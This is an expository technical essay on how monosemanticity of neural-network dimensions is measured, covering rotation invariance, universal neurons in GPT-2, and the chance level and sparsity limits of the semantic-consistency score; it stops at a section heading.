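Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of one input, such as two crops of the same photograph, and dissimilar vectors for different inputs. It usually measures similarity with the *inner product*, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a contrastive training objective based on the inner product cannot determine which axes the concepts end up on.

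Let f(x) be the network's vector for input x, and let R be any rotation matrix. Rotations satisfy RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, so for any two inputs x and x′:

(Rf(x))ᵀ(Rf(x′)) = f(x)ᵀRᵀRf(x′) = f(x)ᵀf(x′)

A rotation preserves every inner product, so it also preserves any loss that depends only on inner products. If f minimizes such a loss, then so does Rf for every rotation R. The argument also covers losses based on distances, because the squared distance between u and v is uᵀu + vᵀv − 2uᵀv. Wang, Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with image models, but the proof does not depend on the kind of input.

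Suppose a network gives every input of class A the vector (1, 0) and every input of class B the vector (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives:

| | Class A | Class B | A with A | B with B | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inner products in the last three columns are identical up to rounding. But each axis, which was non-zero for only one class before the rotation, is now non-zero for both. The second axis is now 0.71 on every input. If the classes are equally common, its semantic-consistency score, the share of its activating set that belongs to one class, has dropped from 100% to 50%. The first axis is positive for A and negative for B, like the dimension h = x₁ − x₂, so its score depends on whether negative values count as activations.

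The common measures of similarity between whole representations give the two versions a perfect match:

| Measure | How it compares two models | Why rotation makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | through each model's table of inner products between inputs | the table doesn't change |
| Comparison of distance tables | through the straight-line distances between inputs | the distances don't change |
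| Orthogonal Procrustes | by rotating one representation to fit the other, then measuring what is left over | the fitting step undoes the rotation |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | by finding the weighted sums of dimensions that correlate best | the best weights change to compensate |

A linear classifier has the same limitation, since it can learn rotated weights and separate the classes just as well. These measures are useful for finding out whether two models represent the same information, but two models can match perfectly on all of them while one has only monosemantic dimensions and the other has none.

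Some similarity measures depend on the axes. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses one called the soft-matching correlation score, which pairs the units of two networks so that their responses to the same stimuli correlate as strongly as possible. The pairing is one-to-one if the networks have the same number of units; otherwise, each unit can divide its weight among several partners. Rotating one network would usually lower the score. But a high score means only that the units correspond. Two networks whose units contained the same mixtures of concepts would also match well, so measuring monosemanticity requires examining what each dimension responds to.

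### What gives a model privileged axes

Scoring individual dimensions makes most sense when a model has *privileged axes*, which are coordinates that the architecture or training singles out, so that rotating the representation would change something. Several parts of a network can create these axes.

The most familiar is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. In the example, ReLU leaves the original vector for class B, (0, 1), unchanged. It turns the rotated vector, (−0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0.71), and rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5). Rotating the input to a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. For this reason, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, study the outputs of activation functions, which they expect to be more likely to have independent meanings. This is only a tendency, because most neurons in a language model are polysemantic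 even though they have privileged axes.

Requiring all entries to be non-negative can fix the axes even more firmly. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive, so it is zero only if no dimension is active for both vectors. A loss that pushes the inner product of two unrelated classes down to zero therefore makes the classes use separate dimensions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues impose this requirement by adding a ReLU at the end of the network. About 90% of the dimensions were then zero on any given image. The ReLU also left some dimensions permanently inactive, in one case 86 out of 512.

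They also prove that under certain conditions any two solutions differ only in the order and scale of their dimensions. One condition is that each class has at least one example that belongs to it alone. This matters because if two classes had vectors at 25 and 65 degrees from the first axis, both could turn another 10 degrees without either getting a negative entry, so requiring non-negative entries wouldn't fix the axes. Vectors at 0 and 90 degrees can't turn together in either direction without one of them getting a negative entry. The proof assumes that the classes underlying the data are well defined, and a language model's concepts may not be.

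Sparsity penalties also favour some axes over others. The sum of the absolute values of (1, 0) is 1, while for (0.71, 0.71) it is 1.42. A penalty on this sum, as in the original method for sparse autoencoders, therefore favours vectors along the axes. A penalty on the sum of squares would not, since that sum is 1 for both vectors.

The training algorithm can also make the result of training depend on the choice of axes. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, does this by adjusting the step size separately for each parameter. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared training runs in the original coordinates with runs in rotated ones. For plain gradient descent, and for a variant of Adam without the separate step sizes, the results agreed to within rounding error. With ordinary Adam, the rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size, although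 reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs changed nothing. But the rotated runs recovered the solution about as well as the unrotated ones, with an average difference of −0.008 ± 0.017 over twelve problem instances. This experiment therefore gives no reason to think that Adam aligns the axes with concepts.

The residual stream has no axes preferred by design, because a change of coordinates can be offset by changing the weights. *ARO* (2026) shows why this works for rotations in transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This number depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match can therefore change every score computed from its coordinates without changing the transformer's function.

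Attention has similar symmetries, which designers can remove. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) does so by adding random biases that the model doesn't learn. Breaking the symmetry completely in a space of d dimensions takes at least d independent preferred directions. With only one, the space can still rotate around that direction, as a globe turns on its axis.

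### Matching dimensions one to one

If dimensions have stable meanings, separately trained models might develop the same ones. To test this, researchers look for pairs of dimensions, one in each model, that activate on the same inputs. Much of the early work used image models. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) developed a theory of matches between groups of neurons. In this theory, many one-to-one matches would mean that two networks had learned very similar representations neuron by neuron. If only large groups matched, the individual neurons would differ even if the networks represented the same information overall. The study found very low similarity between networks that started from different random weights.

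Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five versions of GPT-2 with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's starting weights). The models had the same architecture and training data, which made matches more likely. For each neuron in one model, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens of text, and kept the best match in each model.

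With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will match fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. They called the difference the *excess correlation*:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match after rotation)

If neurons were no more special than random directions, the difference would be about zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met it. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, so the paper reports a range of 1–5%.

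Gurnee and colleagues had expected universal neurons to be monosemantic more often, and much of what they found fits. Most universal neurons had low values on nearly all tokens and occasionally very high ones, as expected of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The activations of non-universal neurons roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests for properties such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural". They sorted the neurons into a few families, the most common of which responded to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter alone and less strongly to tokens starting with it. Other universal neurons responded to the previous token, the position in the text, grammar, or topics such as places in Canada.

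A good match doesn't prove that a neuron has one meaning. Many universal neurons had near duplicates in the same model, and one of the explanations that Gurnee and colleagues consider most likely is that the duplicates share a common concept but each also responds to different rare ones. The rare concepts would barely affect the correlation, because they affect so few tokens. A neuron without a match can still be monosemantic, since another model might represent the same concept with three neurons, none of which matches it closely.

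Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the higher share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small might mean that these neurons become rarer in larger models, but they left the question open. Pythia-160M is evidence against this explanation. It is about the same size as GPT-2 small, but its share is less than a third as large, so something other than size must affect the share.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* by studying when these neurons appear. They used five versions of GPT-2 small at three points in training, with a smaller sample of 5 million tokens. The universal share rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints. The share depended heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold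 of 0.6.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and found that this changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons made little difference. Taken literally, this would mean that about 95% of GPT-2's MLP neurons barely affect its predictions, which is surprising, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The experiment tested how much universal neurons affect the model's predictions, not whether each has a single meaning.

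### Comparing scores when dimensions have no counterparts

Matching neurons between models isn't always possible, because models from different families often split text into different tokens and so have no shared positions at which to compare activations. Matching also takes much longer for large models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that matching two models of around 100 million parameters took about 30 minutes on eight graphics processors, while two models of around 30 billion took about 24 hours. If only a few percent of neurons have a counterpart in the other model, a comparison of matched neurons also leaves out nearly all the neurons.

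Researchers can compare two models by scoring each dimension separately and comparing the two sets of scores. They might find, for example, that 60% of one model's dimensions score above 0.9, compared with 40% of the other's. Dimension 212 in one model doesn't have to correspond to any dimension in the other, and the models can have different numbers of dimensions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared contrastive models with and without the non-negativity requirement in this way.

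The two designs can give different results without contradicting each other. Two models could have identical distributions of scores and no neurons in common, or share a set of highly monosemantic neurons and differ in the rest. The result of comparing distributions also depends on which dimensions are counted (some may never activate) and on whether the researcher compares averages, medians or shares above a threshold. An average can hide large differences between groups of neurons.

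*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* divides neurons into those with a match in another model, which it calls Rosetta neurons, and those without. It predicts that Rosetta neurons become increasingly selective relative to the rest as models grow. For language models, it estimates selectivity from each neuron's effect on the vocabulary, so a neuron that strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the others counts as selective. The paper uses this estimate as a proxy for comparing groups of neurons and doesn't claim to settle which individual neurons are monosemantic. If the prediction holds, the question of whether larger models have more monosemantic neurons may have no single answer, because different groups of neurons change at different rates.

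### Do better models have fewer monosemantic neurons?

Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or hinder a language model. Wang, Di and colleagues hypothesized that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and therefore proposed that training methods deliberately inhibit these neurons.

Their main motivation came from an experiment on the Pythia models. They located neurons that responded to French text in models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, then switched each one off. The loss on French text rose in all three, but less in the larger models. Larger models may depend less on monosemantic neurons, or they may have several French neurons, so that switching one off raises the loss less even if all of them are perfectly monosemantic.

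To find monosemantic neurons during training, when labelled concepts aren't available, Wang, Di and colleagues defined a score called the Monosemantic Scale:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z is a neuron's value on the current input, z̄ is its average over earlier inputs, and S² is the variance of those earlier values. A neuron with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has φ = 9 when its value is 7. The idea is that a monosemantic neuron usually stays near its average and moves far from it when its concept appears.

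But the formula measures only how rare and how strong a neuron's activations are, not what the activating inputs have in common. Suppose a neuron has some fixed positive value on a fraction p of inputs and is zero on the rest. Its average is p times that value, so φ = (1 − p)/p on the inputs that activate it. At p = 0.01, φ is 99, whether the activating inputs are all in French or half in French and half about football. The latent for Socrates and Los Angeles, active on 0.01% of tokens, would score 9,999.

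These neurons were harder to inhibit than to find. If training replaces a neuron's value with its average and then adjusts the model as usual, the neuron can respond more strongly, because the adjustment compensates for the missing value. Wang, Di and colleagues' method also passes the average to later layers, but it reverses the sign of the adjustment to the neuron itself. In their example, a neuron has an average value of 1 and a value of 7 on pictures of cats. Their update lowers the 7 to 6, while the simpler method raises it to 8.

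The gains were small. BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after tuning. On ImageNet, an image-classification task, the tuned method improved the accuracy of three models by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. One of the simpler methods, which the paper argues makes neurons more monosemantic, also raised BERT's average, to 79.8. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing neurons during training, regardless of how monosemantic they become.

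*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) extends this approach to already trained models and offers more direct evidence about the effect of model size. It sampled 1,000 random neurons from each of several Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, it found the concept with the highest average φ in a labelled dataset, then compared the neuron's scores on that concept with its scores on all inputs. Both the gap and the average score on the best concept were smaller in larger models. The study concludes that larger models are less monosemantic.

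This compares distributions, since the 1,000 neurons in one model have no counterparts in another. It supports claims about the typical neuron but is weak evidence of how many monosemantic neurons a model has. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the 6.9-billion-parameter one has about 524,000, so the share of monosemantic neurons could fall by a factor of 40 and their number still rise slightly. The result also depends on which concepts the datasets label. If larger models have neurons for narrower, unlabeled concepts, those neurons would look less monosemantic than they are.

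*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, by Yan and colleagues, argues the opposite position. It uses two proxies, neither of which looks at individual concepts. One, which comes from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, multiplies the size of a neuron's input weights by its bias (the constant added before the activation function). In a toy model with n concepts that never occur together, the product is

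bias × weight size = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This product is 0 for four concepts, −1 for six and about −6.5 for twelve, so a lower product suggests that neurons represent more concepts. Yan and colleagues found no consistent relation between the product and model size. Pythia-410M appeared more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, as the inhibition hypothesis predicts, but Pythia-1B appeared less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL scored higher than the smaller GPT-2 medium, but GPT-Neo-2.7B, the largest of the four, scored lowest.

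The product probably doesn't mean the same thing in real models. Gurnee and colleagues found in their later study of GPT-2 that universal neurons, which seem more likely than others to be monosemantic, typically have large weights and strongly negative biases. The product would be very low for these neurons, which would classify them as highly polysemantic.

Since differences in data and training make comparisons between models unreliable, Yan and colleagues put more weight on changes within a single model. They measured the effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. DPO raised the product in the earlier layers of three GPT-2 models, but not in the later ones. The Llama models have no bias terms, so for them they used a second proxy, decorrelation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's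 activations on different inputs. DPO raised decorrelation in Llama-2-7B.

Cosine similarity is an inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so rotation doesn't change it. In the example with classes A and B, decorrelation between the classes is 1 both before and after the rotation, although each axis responds to one class before it and to both classes after it. An increase in decorrelation means that a model's representations of different inputs are less similar, but it doesn't mean that any dimension has fewer meanings.

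Yan and colleagues then added a penalty to DPO to decorrelate activations. GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers met each dataset's criteria. On a toxicity dataset, the success rate of Llama-2-7B rose from 44% to 56%, and that of its chat version from 30% to 43%. For Llama-3-8B, it rose only from 56% to 57%. The penalty, like the proxy, is unaffected by rotation, so it favours no particular axes. Yan and colleagues also tried a penalty on the absolute values of activations, which does favour some axes, and it did worse in eight of nine comparisons. This suggests that the benefit came from keeping inputs distinct, whether or not individual dimensions became more monosemantic.

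The two sides' claims are less opposed than their papers' titles suggest, and both could be right. Wang, Di and colleagues mainly address differences between small and large models, while Yan and colleagues mainly address what happens to one model during fine-tuning. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the question of whether to inhibit or encourage monosemanticity as unsettled. That seems right, but the more basic problem is that neither side measured whether neurons had single meanings. One used a score for rare, strong activations, and the other used weight statistics and a quantity that can't distinguish one set of axes from another.

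### Is a coordinate an arbitrary unit?

All of these comparisons assume that individual coordinates are worth scoring. A critic could object that the axes are an accident of how the model stores its numbers. If the model represents concepts as directions, a low score may mean only that those directions don't line up with the axes. The low rate of universal neurons fits this objection, and Gurnee and colleagues took it as evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

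The objection is largely correct for the residual stream, because rotating its coordinates need not change what the model does. Any preference for particular axes would have to come from something like the Adam optimizer, and there is little reason to expect those axes to match concepts.

The objection is weaker for neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested it by comparing two hypotheses. The *arbitrary basis* hypothesis is that separately trained networks learn similar representations with randomly rotated axes, while the *convergent basis* hypothesis is that the axes themselves become similar. The study gradually rotated networks' representations and measured how well their units matched. Across varied architectures and training data, the original axes matched better than chance, which supports the convergent basis hypothesis. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a possible explanation,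 arguing mathematically that a hard enough task can by itself force networks with minimal solutions to adopt the same axes. But a small group of strongly matched neurons, like the 1–5% in GPT-2, might be enough to produce a better-than-chance match.

To check whether the axes matter for a particular score, researchers can also score a layer's dimensions, apply a random rotation to its activations, and score the rotated dimensions, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for correlations. If the original dimensions score no higher than the rotated ones, the layer's coordinates are no better as units than random directions. A threshold that suited the original dimensions may not suit the rotated ones, because rotating sparse, non-negative activations produces many small values of both signs.

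The latents of a sparse autoencoder are not arbitrary in this sense, because the ReLU and the sparsity penalty single out their axes. But those axes belong to the autoencoder, not the language model. So if one model's latents score higher than another's, the cause may be a difference between the models or in how researchers trained the two autoencoders.

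## The semantic-consistency score

The semantic-consistency score is the share of a dimension's activating inputs that belong to the most common class among them. It requires a dataset in which every input has a class label, and it treats each class as one concept.

Let n be the number of inputs on which the dimension's value exceeds a threshold, and let n_c be the number of those inputs that belong to class c. Then

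score = (largest n_c) / n

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 excerpts, 200 from each of ten kinds of text, and records the highest value that latent 212 reaches on each one. At a threshold of 1, the latent activates on 200 excerpts: 120 legal texts, 60 recipes and 20 texts of other kinds. Legal text is the most common kind among these, so the score is 120/200, or 0.60. The 80 legal excerpts that don't activate the latent don't affect the score. The score therefore measures how consistent the inputs that activate a dimension are, but not how reliably the dimension detects a concept.

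The threshold can change the result completely:

| Threshold | Activating excerpts | Legal | Recipes | Other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 500 | 170 | 130 | 200 | 0.34 |
| none (every excerpt counts) | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.10 |

A score is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. A dimension that never activates has no score, because n is zero.

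### Where the score came from

The score comes from research on image models. Wang and colleagues used it in 2024, under the name "class consistency rate", to test non-negative contrastive learning. This method puts a ReLU at the end of a contrastive network to stop its features from rotating freely.

Their starting point was a standard contrastive loss. Let f(x) be the network's feature vector for an image x, let x⁺ be an altered copy of the same image, and let the vectors f(xᵢ⁻) come from other images. The loss for x is

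loss = −log [ exp(f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)ᵀf(xᵢ⁻)) ) ]

The non-negative version keeps this formula and replaces f(x) with ReLU(f(x)) throughout.

The idea has a precedent in non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. In 1999, Lee and Seung found that the method picked out recognisable parts of faces in photographs. Wang and colleagues proved that, for one contrastive loss, training with non-negative features is equivalent to factorising a table of how often two altered images come from the same original.

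They also worked out what ideal training would produce. If the images come from a set of hidden classes and there is one dimension per class, an optimal value for the dimension of class c on image x is

P(c | x) / √P(c)

where P(c | x) is the probability that x belongs to the class and P(c) is the share of all images that do. A picture that certainly belongs to a class making up 1% of the data would have the value 10 on that class's dimension and zero on the others. The hidden classes can be finer than the dataset's labels, so the label "dog" might cover one hidden class per breed. As long as the hidden classes don't overlap and each falls within one label, every dimension would have a semantic-consistency score of 100%. Real networks have come nowhere near this.

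### Scores and label noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used the score to study whether monosemantic features make classifiers more robust. They trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two collections of photographs with 100 classes each. They compared three sets of 2,048 features: ordinary contrastive features, the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on a contrastive network, and non-negative contrastive features. They called the ordinary features polysemantic and the other two sets monosemantic.

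For the main test, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them with up to 90% of the labels wrong. Each wrong label was picked at random from the other 99 classes. Even at the highest noise rate, an image had its correct label 10% of the time and any particular wrong label only about 0.9% of the time, so the classifier could still learn from the labels.

| Dataset | Features | Semantic consistency | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 90% wrong labels |
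|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary contrastive | 1.0% | 54.6% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | sparse autoencoder | 3.1% | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | non-negative contrastive | 8.2% | 52.8% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | ordinary contrastive | 1.0% | 66.8% | 34.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | sparse autoencoder | 7.2% | 66.1% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | non-negative contrastive | 12.3% | 66.8% | 48.1% |

The "monosemantic" features were no better than the ordinary ones when the labels were clean, and on CIFAR-100 the non-negative features were 1.8 points worse. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the features with higher scores gave higher accuracy on both datasets.

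Non-negative features helped less with other kinds of difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues added strong random noise to the ImageNet-100 test images, accuracy was 28.9% with ordinary features and 33.3% with non-negative ones. On sketches of the same objects, it was 23.5% with ordinary features and 25.2% with non-negative ones. When they fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the training images, the non-negative version did worse on the training images (83.6% against 88.5%) but better on new ones (52.9% against 49.2%), which suggests it overfitted less. After fine-tuning on a fifth of the images, the average semantic-consistency score was 2.1% for the ordinary method and 18.4% for the non-negative one.

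These results are good evidence that non-negative and sparse features help a classifier cope with bad labels. They may help because their dimensions have clearer meanings, but that depends on what the differences in score represent.

### The chance level

If a dimension is active on every input, its activating set is the whole dataset, and its score is the largest class's share of that dataset. In a balanced set of 100 classes, this is 1%. No dimension can score lower, because 100 classes can't each make up less than 1% of the activating set. An average of 1.0% therefore means practically every dimension is at the minimum.

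Ordinary contrastive features would all score 1% if any non-zero value counted as an activation, because hardly any of their values are zero. In the figure that introduced the score, Wang and colleagues treated values smaller than 0.00001 as zero when they measured sparsity. A similar cut-off for the score would explain the baseline. In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) also found that ordinary features scored exactly at chance, with 10.00% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1.00% on both 100-class datasets.

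A baseline like this contains no information about which images produce an ordinary dimension's high values. In a balanced 100-class dataset, a perfect cat detector would have a value of 1 on every cat image and 0 on all others. Adding 0.01 to every value would make no difference to a linear classifier, which could subtract the constant. But the detector would then be active on every image, so its score would fall from 100% to 1%.

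Sparsity also limits how high a score can be. Suppose a dimension is active on a fraction f of a balanced dataset with C classes. Even if it activates on every member of one class, that class fills only 1/(fC) of the activating set. So

1/C ≤ score ≤ 1/(fC)

with an upper limit of 1 when fC is below 1. The autoencoder in the label-noise experiment kept 256 of its 2,048 latents active on each image, which is 12.5%. A latent that is active on 12.5% of a balanced 100-class dataset can't score above 8%. Latents that are active less often have a higher ceiling, so the average could exceed 8%, but the measured 7.2% on ImageNet-100 is much closer to what that level of sparsity allows than it looks beside 100%.

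Being active on few images raises a dimension's score, even if those images are random. A dimension that is active on only five images scores at least 20%, whatever they show. If it is active on ten images picked at random from 100 classes, there is about a 63% chance that all ten belong to different classes and the score is 10%. Otherwise, the score is at least 20%. With 1,000 random images, the score would typically be a little under 2%.

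Wang and colleagues noticed that many non-negative features activate on only a few examples. A plain average across dimensions gives these features the same weight as any others, although they contribute little to classification. Keeping only the 512 of 2,048 dimensions with the highest average activation left accuracy on ImageNet-100 unchanged at 68.9%, while keeping 512 random ones reduced it to 64.3%.

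At ten points during training on CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between how often each non-negative dimension activated and its score. It ranged from −0.86 to −0.91, where −1 would mean that ranking the dimensions by activity exactly reverses their ranking by score. They attribute the pattern to features shared by many classes, such as blue sky, because contrastive training pushes two copies of one picture to agree on these features but pushes pictures of different things to differ on them. However, the ceiling of 1/(fC) would tend to produce a negative correlation even without this conflict.

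Chance and sparsity don't explain the whole gain. A typical non-negative feature is active on around a tenth of the images. A dimension active on a random tenth would score about 2%, well below the averages of 8.2% and 12.3%. To find out how much of a score reflects meaning, a researcher could shuffle the class labels and recalculate the score. This would give each dimension its own chance level, based on how often it activates.

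### What a score of 12% means

If the most frequent class makes up 12.3% of an activating set, the set must include at least nine classes, because eight classes at 12.3% each would account for only 98.4% of it. A dimension with that score is not monosemantic in the usual sense when measured against the dataset's labels. Zhang and colleagues call these features monosemantic, but their numbers support only the claim that the features are more selective for the labelled classes than ordinary features are, at the chosen threshold.

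The labels may also be too narrow. The score would be the same whether the nine classes were breeds of dog or unrelated objects. Most people would call blue sky a single concept, but a dimension for it would also score poorly because it would activate on birds, aeroplanes and boats.

Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. When Cui and colleagues retrained the non-negative method, it scored 53.82% on CIFAR-10 and 9.91% on CIFAR-100. Relative to chance, the CIFAR-100 score is higher, at 9.9 times the chance level compared with 5.4 times for CIFAR-10. Dividing by chance does not obviously make the scores comparable either, because a perfect dimension would score 10 times chance on CIFAR-10 and 100 times chance on CIFAR-100.

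Scores well above 12% are possible. Cui and colleagues added a gate to each dimension that can switch it off for individual images, with a penalty for leaving too many switched on. This raised the average on ImageNet-100 from 14.93% to 36.14%, which is still low enough that an average-scoring dimension must respond to at least three classes. A second way of training the same gates produced only 11.66%, so the gain depends heavily on how the gates are trained. The gates are meant to suppress features that many classes share, which are the features the score penalises. More than doubling the score hardly changed accuracy on clean images, which was 70.4% with gates and 69.6% without.

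### The most active dimensions

To connect robustness more directly with meaning, Zhang and colleagues looked at individual dimensions in classifiers trained with 90% wrong labels. For each image, they found the dimension with the highest activation and took its semantic-consistency score:

| Dataset | Wrongly classified images | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.40% | 14.90% |
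| ImageNet-100 | 16.32% | 22.48% |

Among the classes in ImageNet-100, the classifier was most accurate on boathouses and least accurate on jeans. The images that most activated its most important dimension for boathouses were all of boathouses, while those for jeans came from several classes.

This could be because clearer dimensions protect a classifier from bad labels, or because some images are easier than others. Boathouses may look more alike than photographs of people wearing jeans, which would make it easier both to learn a dimension for them and to classify them. It is also unclear which features the paper used. It describes the network only as a frozen contrastive encoder, but nearly all of an ordinary encoder's dimensions scored 1%, so averages of 9% to 22% suggest either the non-negative version or a stricter threshold.

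Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on the smallest case of superposition. They compare the mixed dimension h = x₁ − x₂ with a dimension that stores only x₁. The task is to tell whether x₁ is larger than x₂. To measure how well a dimension separates the two classes, they use

J = (distance between the class averages) / (σ₀σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within each class. With clean labels, J is about 10.2 for the mixed dimension and 6.2 for x₁. As the share of wrong labels rises, J falls faster for the mixed dimension, and from 25% upwards x₁ has the higher value.

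The crossover seems to result from the formula, because J depends on the units. Halving every value of a dimension halves the distance between the averages but divides σ₀σ₁ by four, so J doubles. The mixed dimension h runs from −1 to 1, while x₁ runs from 0 to 1. Dividing h by two gives them ranges of the same width, and h then has the higher J at every noise rate. It also seems odd to use h as an example of a fragile feature, because its sign always gives the right answer to the task, however noisy the training labels are.

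Their simulation is better evidence because the researchers knew what each dimension represented and did not need a score to identify the monosemantic features. It used 40 concepts and 20 dimensions. The features either mixed the concepts in superposition or represented one concept per dimension and omitted the other 20. With clean labels, accuracy was 0.58 for the mixed features and 0.50 for the unmixed ones. With 90% of the labels wrong, it was 0.26 for the mixed features and 0.31 for the unmixed ones.

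### Text without class labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, usually for its main object, but text has no equivalent. The word "shall" in a contract is English, a verb, part of a legal document and the third word of its sentence, and a language model may have dimensions for all of these. If a researcher labelled passages by topic, as in the invented example of 2,000 excerpts, a dimension that responded to every verb and nothing else would score close to chance.

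Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their work to a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, and with their own sparse variant, MonoLoRA. They had no semantic-consistency score for the result, so they reported the share of intermediate activations that were zero and took a higher share to mean stronger monosemanticity.

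One of the two fine-tuning tasks was to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With MonoLoRA, 37% of activations were zero on the reviews and 46% on a set of prompts that test for unsafe answers. With ordinary LoRA, none were. A separate safety model, ShieldGemma, rated the answers to the safety prompts, giving safer answers lower ratings. The average was 4.83 before fine-tuning, 7.90 after LoRA and 3.53 after MonoLoRA, which also classified the reviews slightly more accurately. On the other task, following general instructions, MonoLoRA's activations were about as sparse, but its safety rating was almost the same as LoRA's, 6.04 against 6.12.

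Sparsity is a poor substitute for the semantic-consistency score, as the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles illustrates. The experiment supports only the claim that a sparser form of fine-tuning preserved safe behaviour better on one of two tasks, and it provides no evidence about what any dimension of Llama-2 represents.

### A judge in place of labels

Hu and colleagues, who looked for "representational atoms" in language models, keep the ratio but replace the fixed classes with a judgment about each set of examples. Their procedure for one sparse autoencoder is to

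1. pick ten of its latents at random;
2. collect the inputs that activate each latent, and sample ten if there are more;
3. find the largest group among them that one concept, attribute or pattern of meaning can explain;
4. divide the size of that group by the number of inputs examined.

The score is |S_max| / |S|, where S is the set of inputs examined and S_max is the largest coherent group within it. The inputs are words in context from Wikipedia, or names of things from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A language model makes the judgments and people check them. For two image generators in the same study, people do all the scoring.

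The score doesn't require anyone to list the concepts in advance, so a latent for verbs can score as well as one for contracts. The random sample also helps because it can include weak activations, such as latent 212's on recipes.

But the score now depends on how broad a pattern the judge accepts. Suppose the ten excerpts for latent 212 are six contracts, three recipes and a remark about a late train. If the judge chooses "legal text", the score is 0.6. If it chooses "text that prescribes actions", the score is 0.9. The original score uses classes fixed beforehand, which avoids this problem but misses every concept outside those classes.

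The chance level is also harder to state. A single excerpt always forms a coherent group, so ten excerpts can't score below 0.1, and a latent that activates on only one input automatically scores 1. Above that minimum, chance depends on how easily the judge finds patterns in unrelated texts. Researchers could estimate it by giving the judge random excerpts without disclosing that they are random. This check seems worthwhile because the top examples of random directions looked coherent in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment.

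Ten examples also give only a rough figure for one latent. If 60% of a latent's activating inputs share a concept, the share in a sample of ten will often be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Averages over many latents vary less, and Hu and colleagues rely on those.

Some language data comes with suitable labels, such as HowNet, a knowledge base of word meanings. For each of 2,135 components of meaning in HowNet, Hu and colleagues searched every layer for the latent that matched it best. They then recorded the share of the latent's activating words that had the component. This is the same ratio as the semantic-consistency score, but with the class chosen in advance. In Gemma-2-2B this share averaged 69%, but the latents activated on only 23% of the words that had the component. Combining an average of 62 latents per component raised this coverage to 99% without lowering the 69%. The single-latent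 figures come from the best matches among up to 3.8 million latents, so a typical latent may do much worse.

### Fidelity and stability

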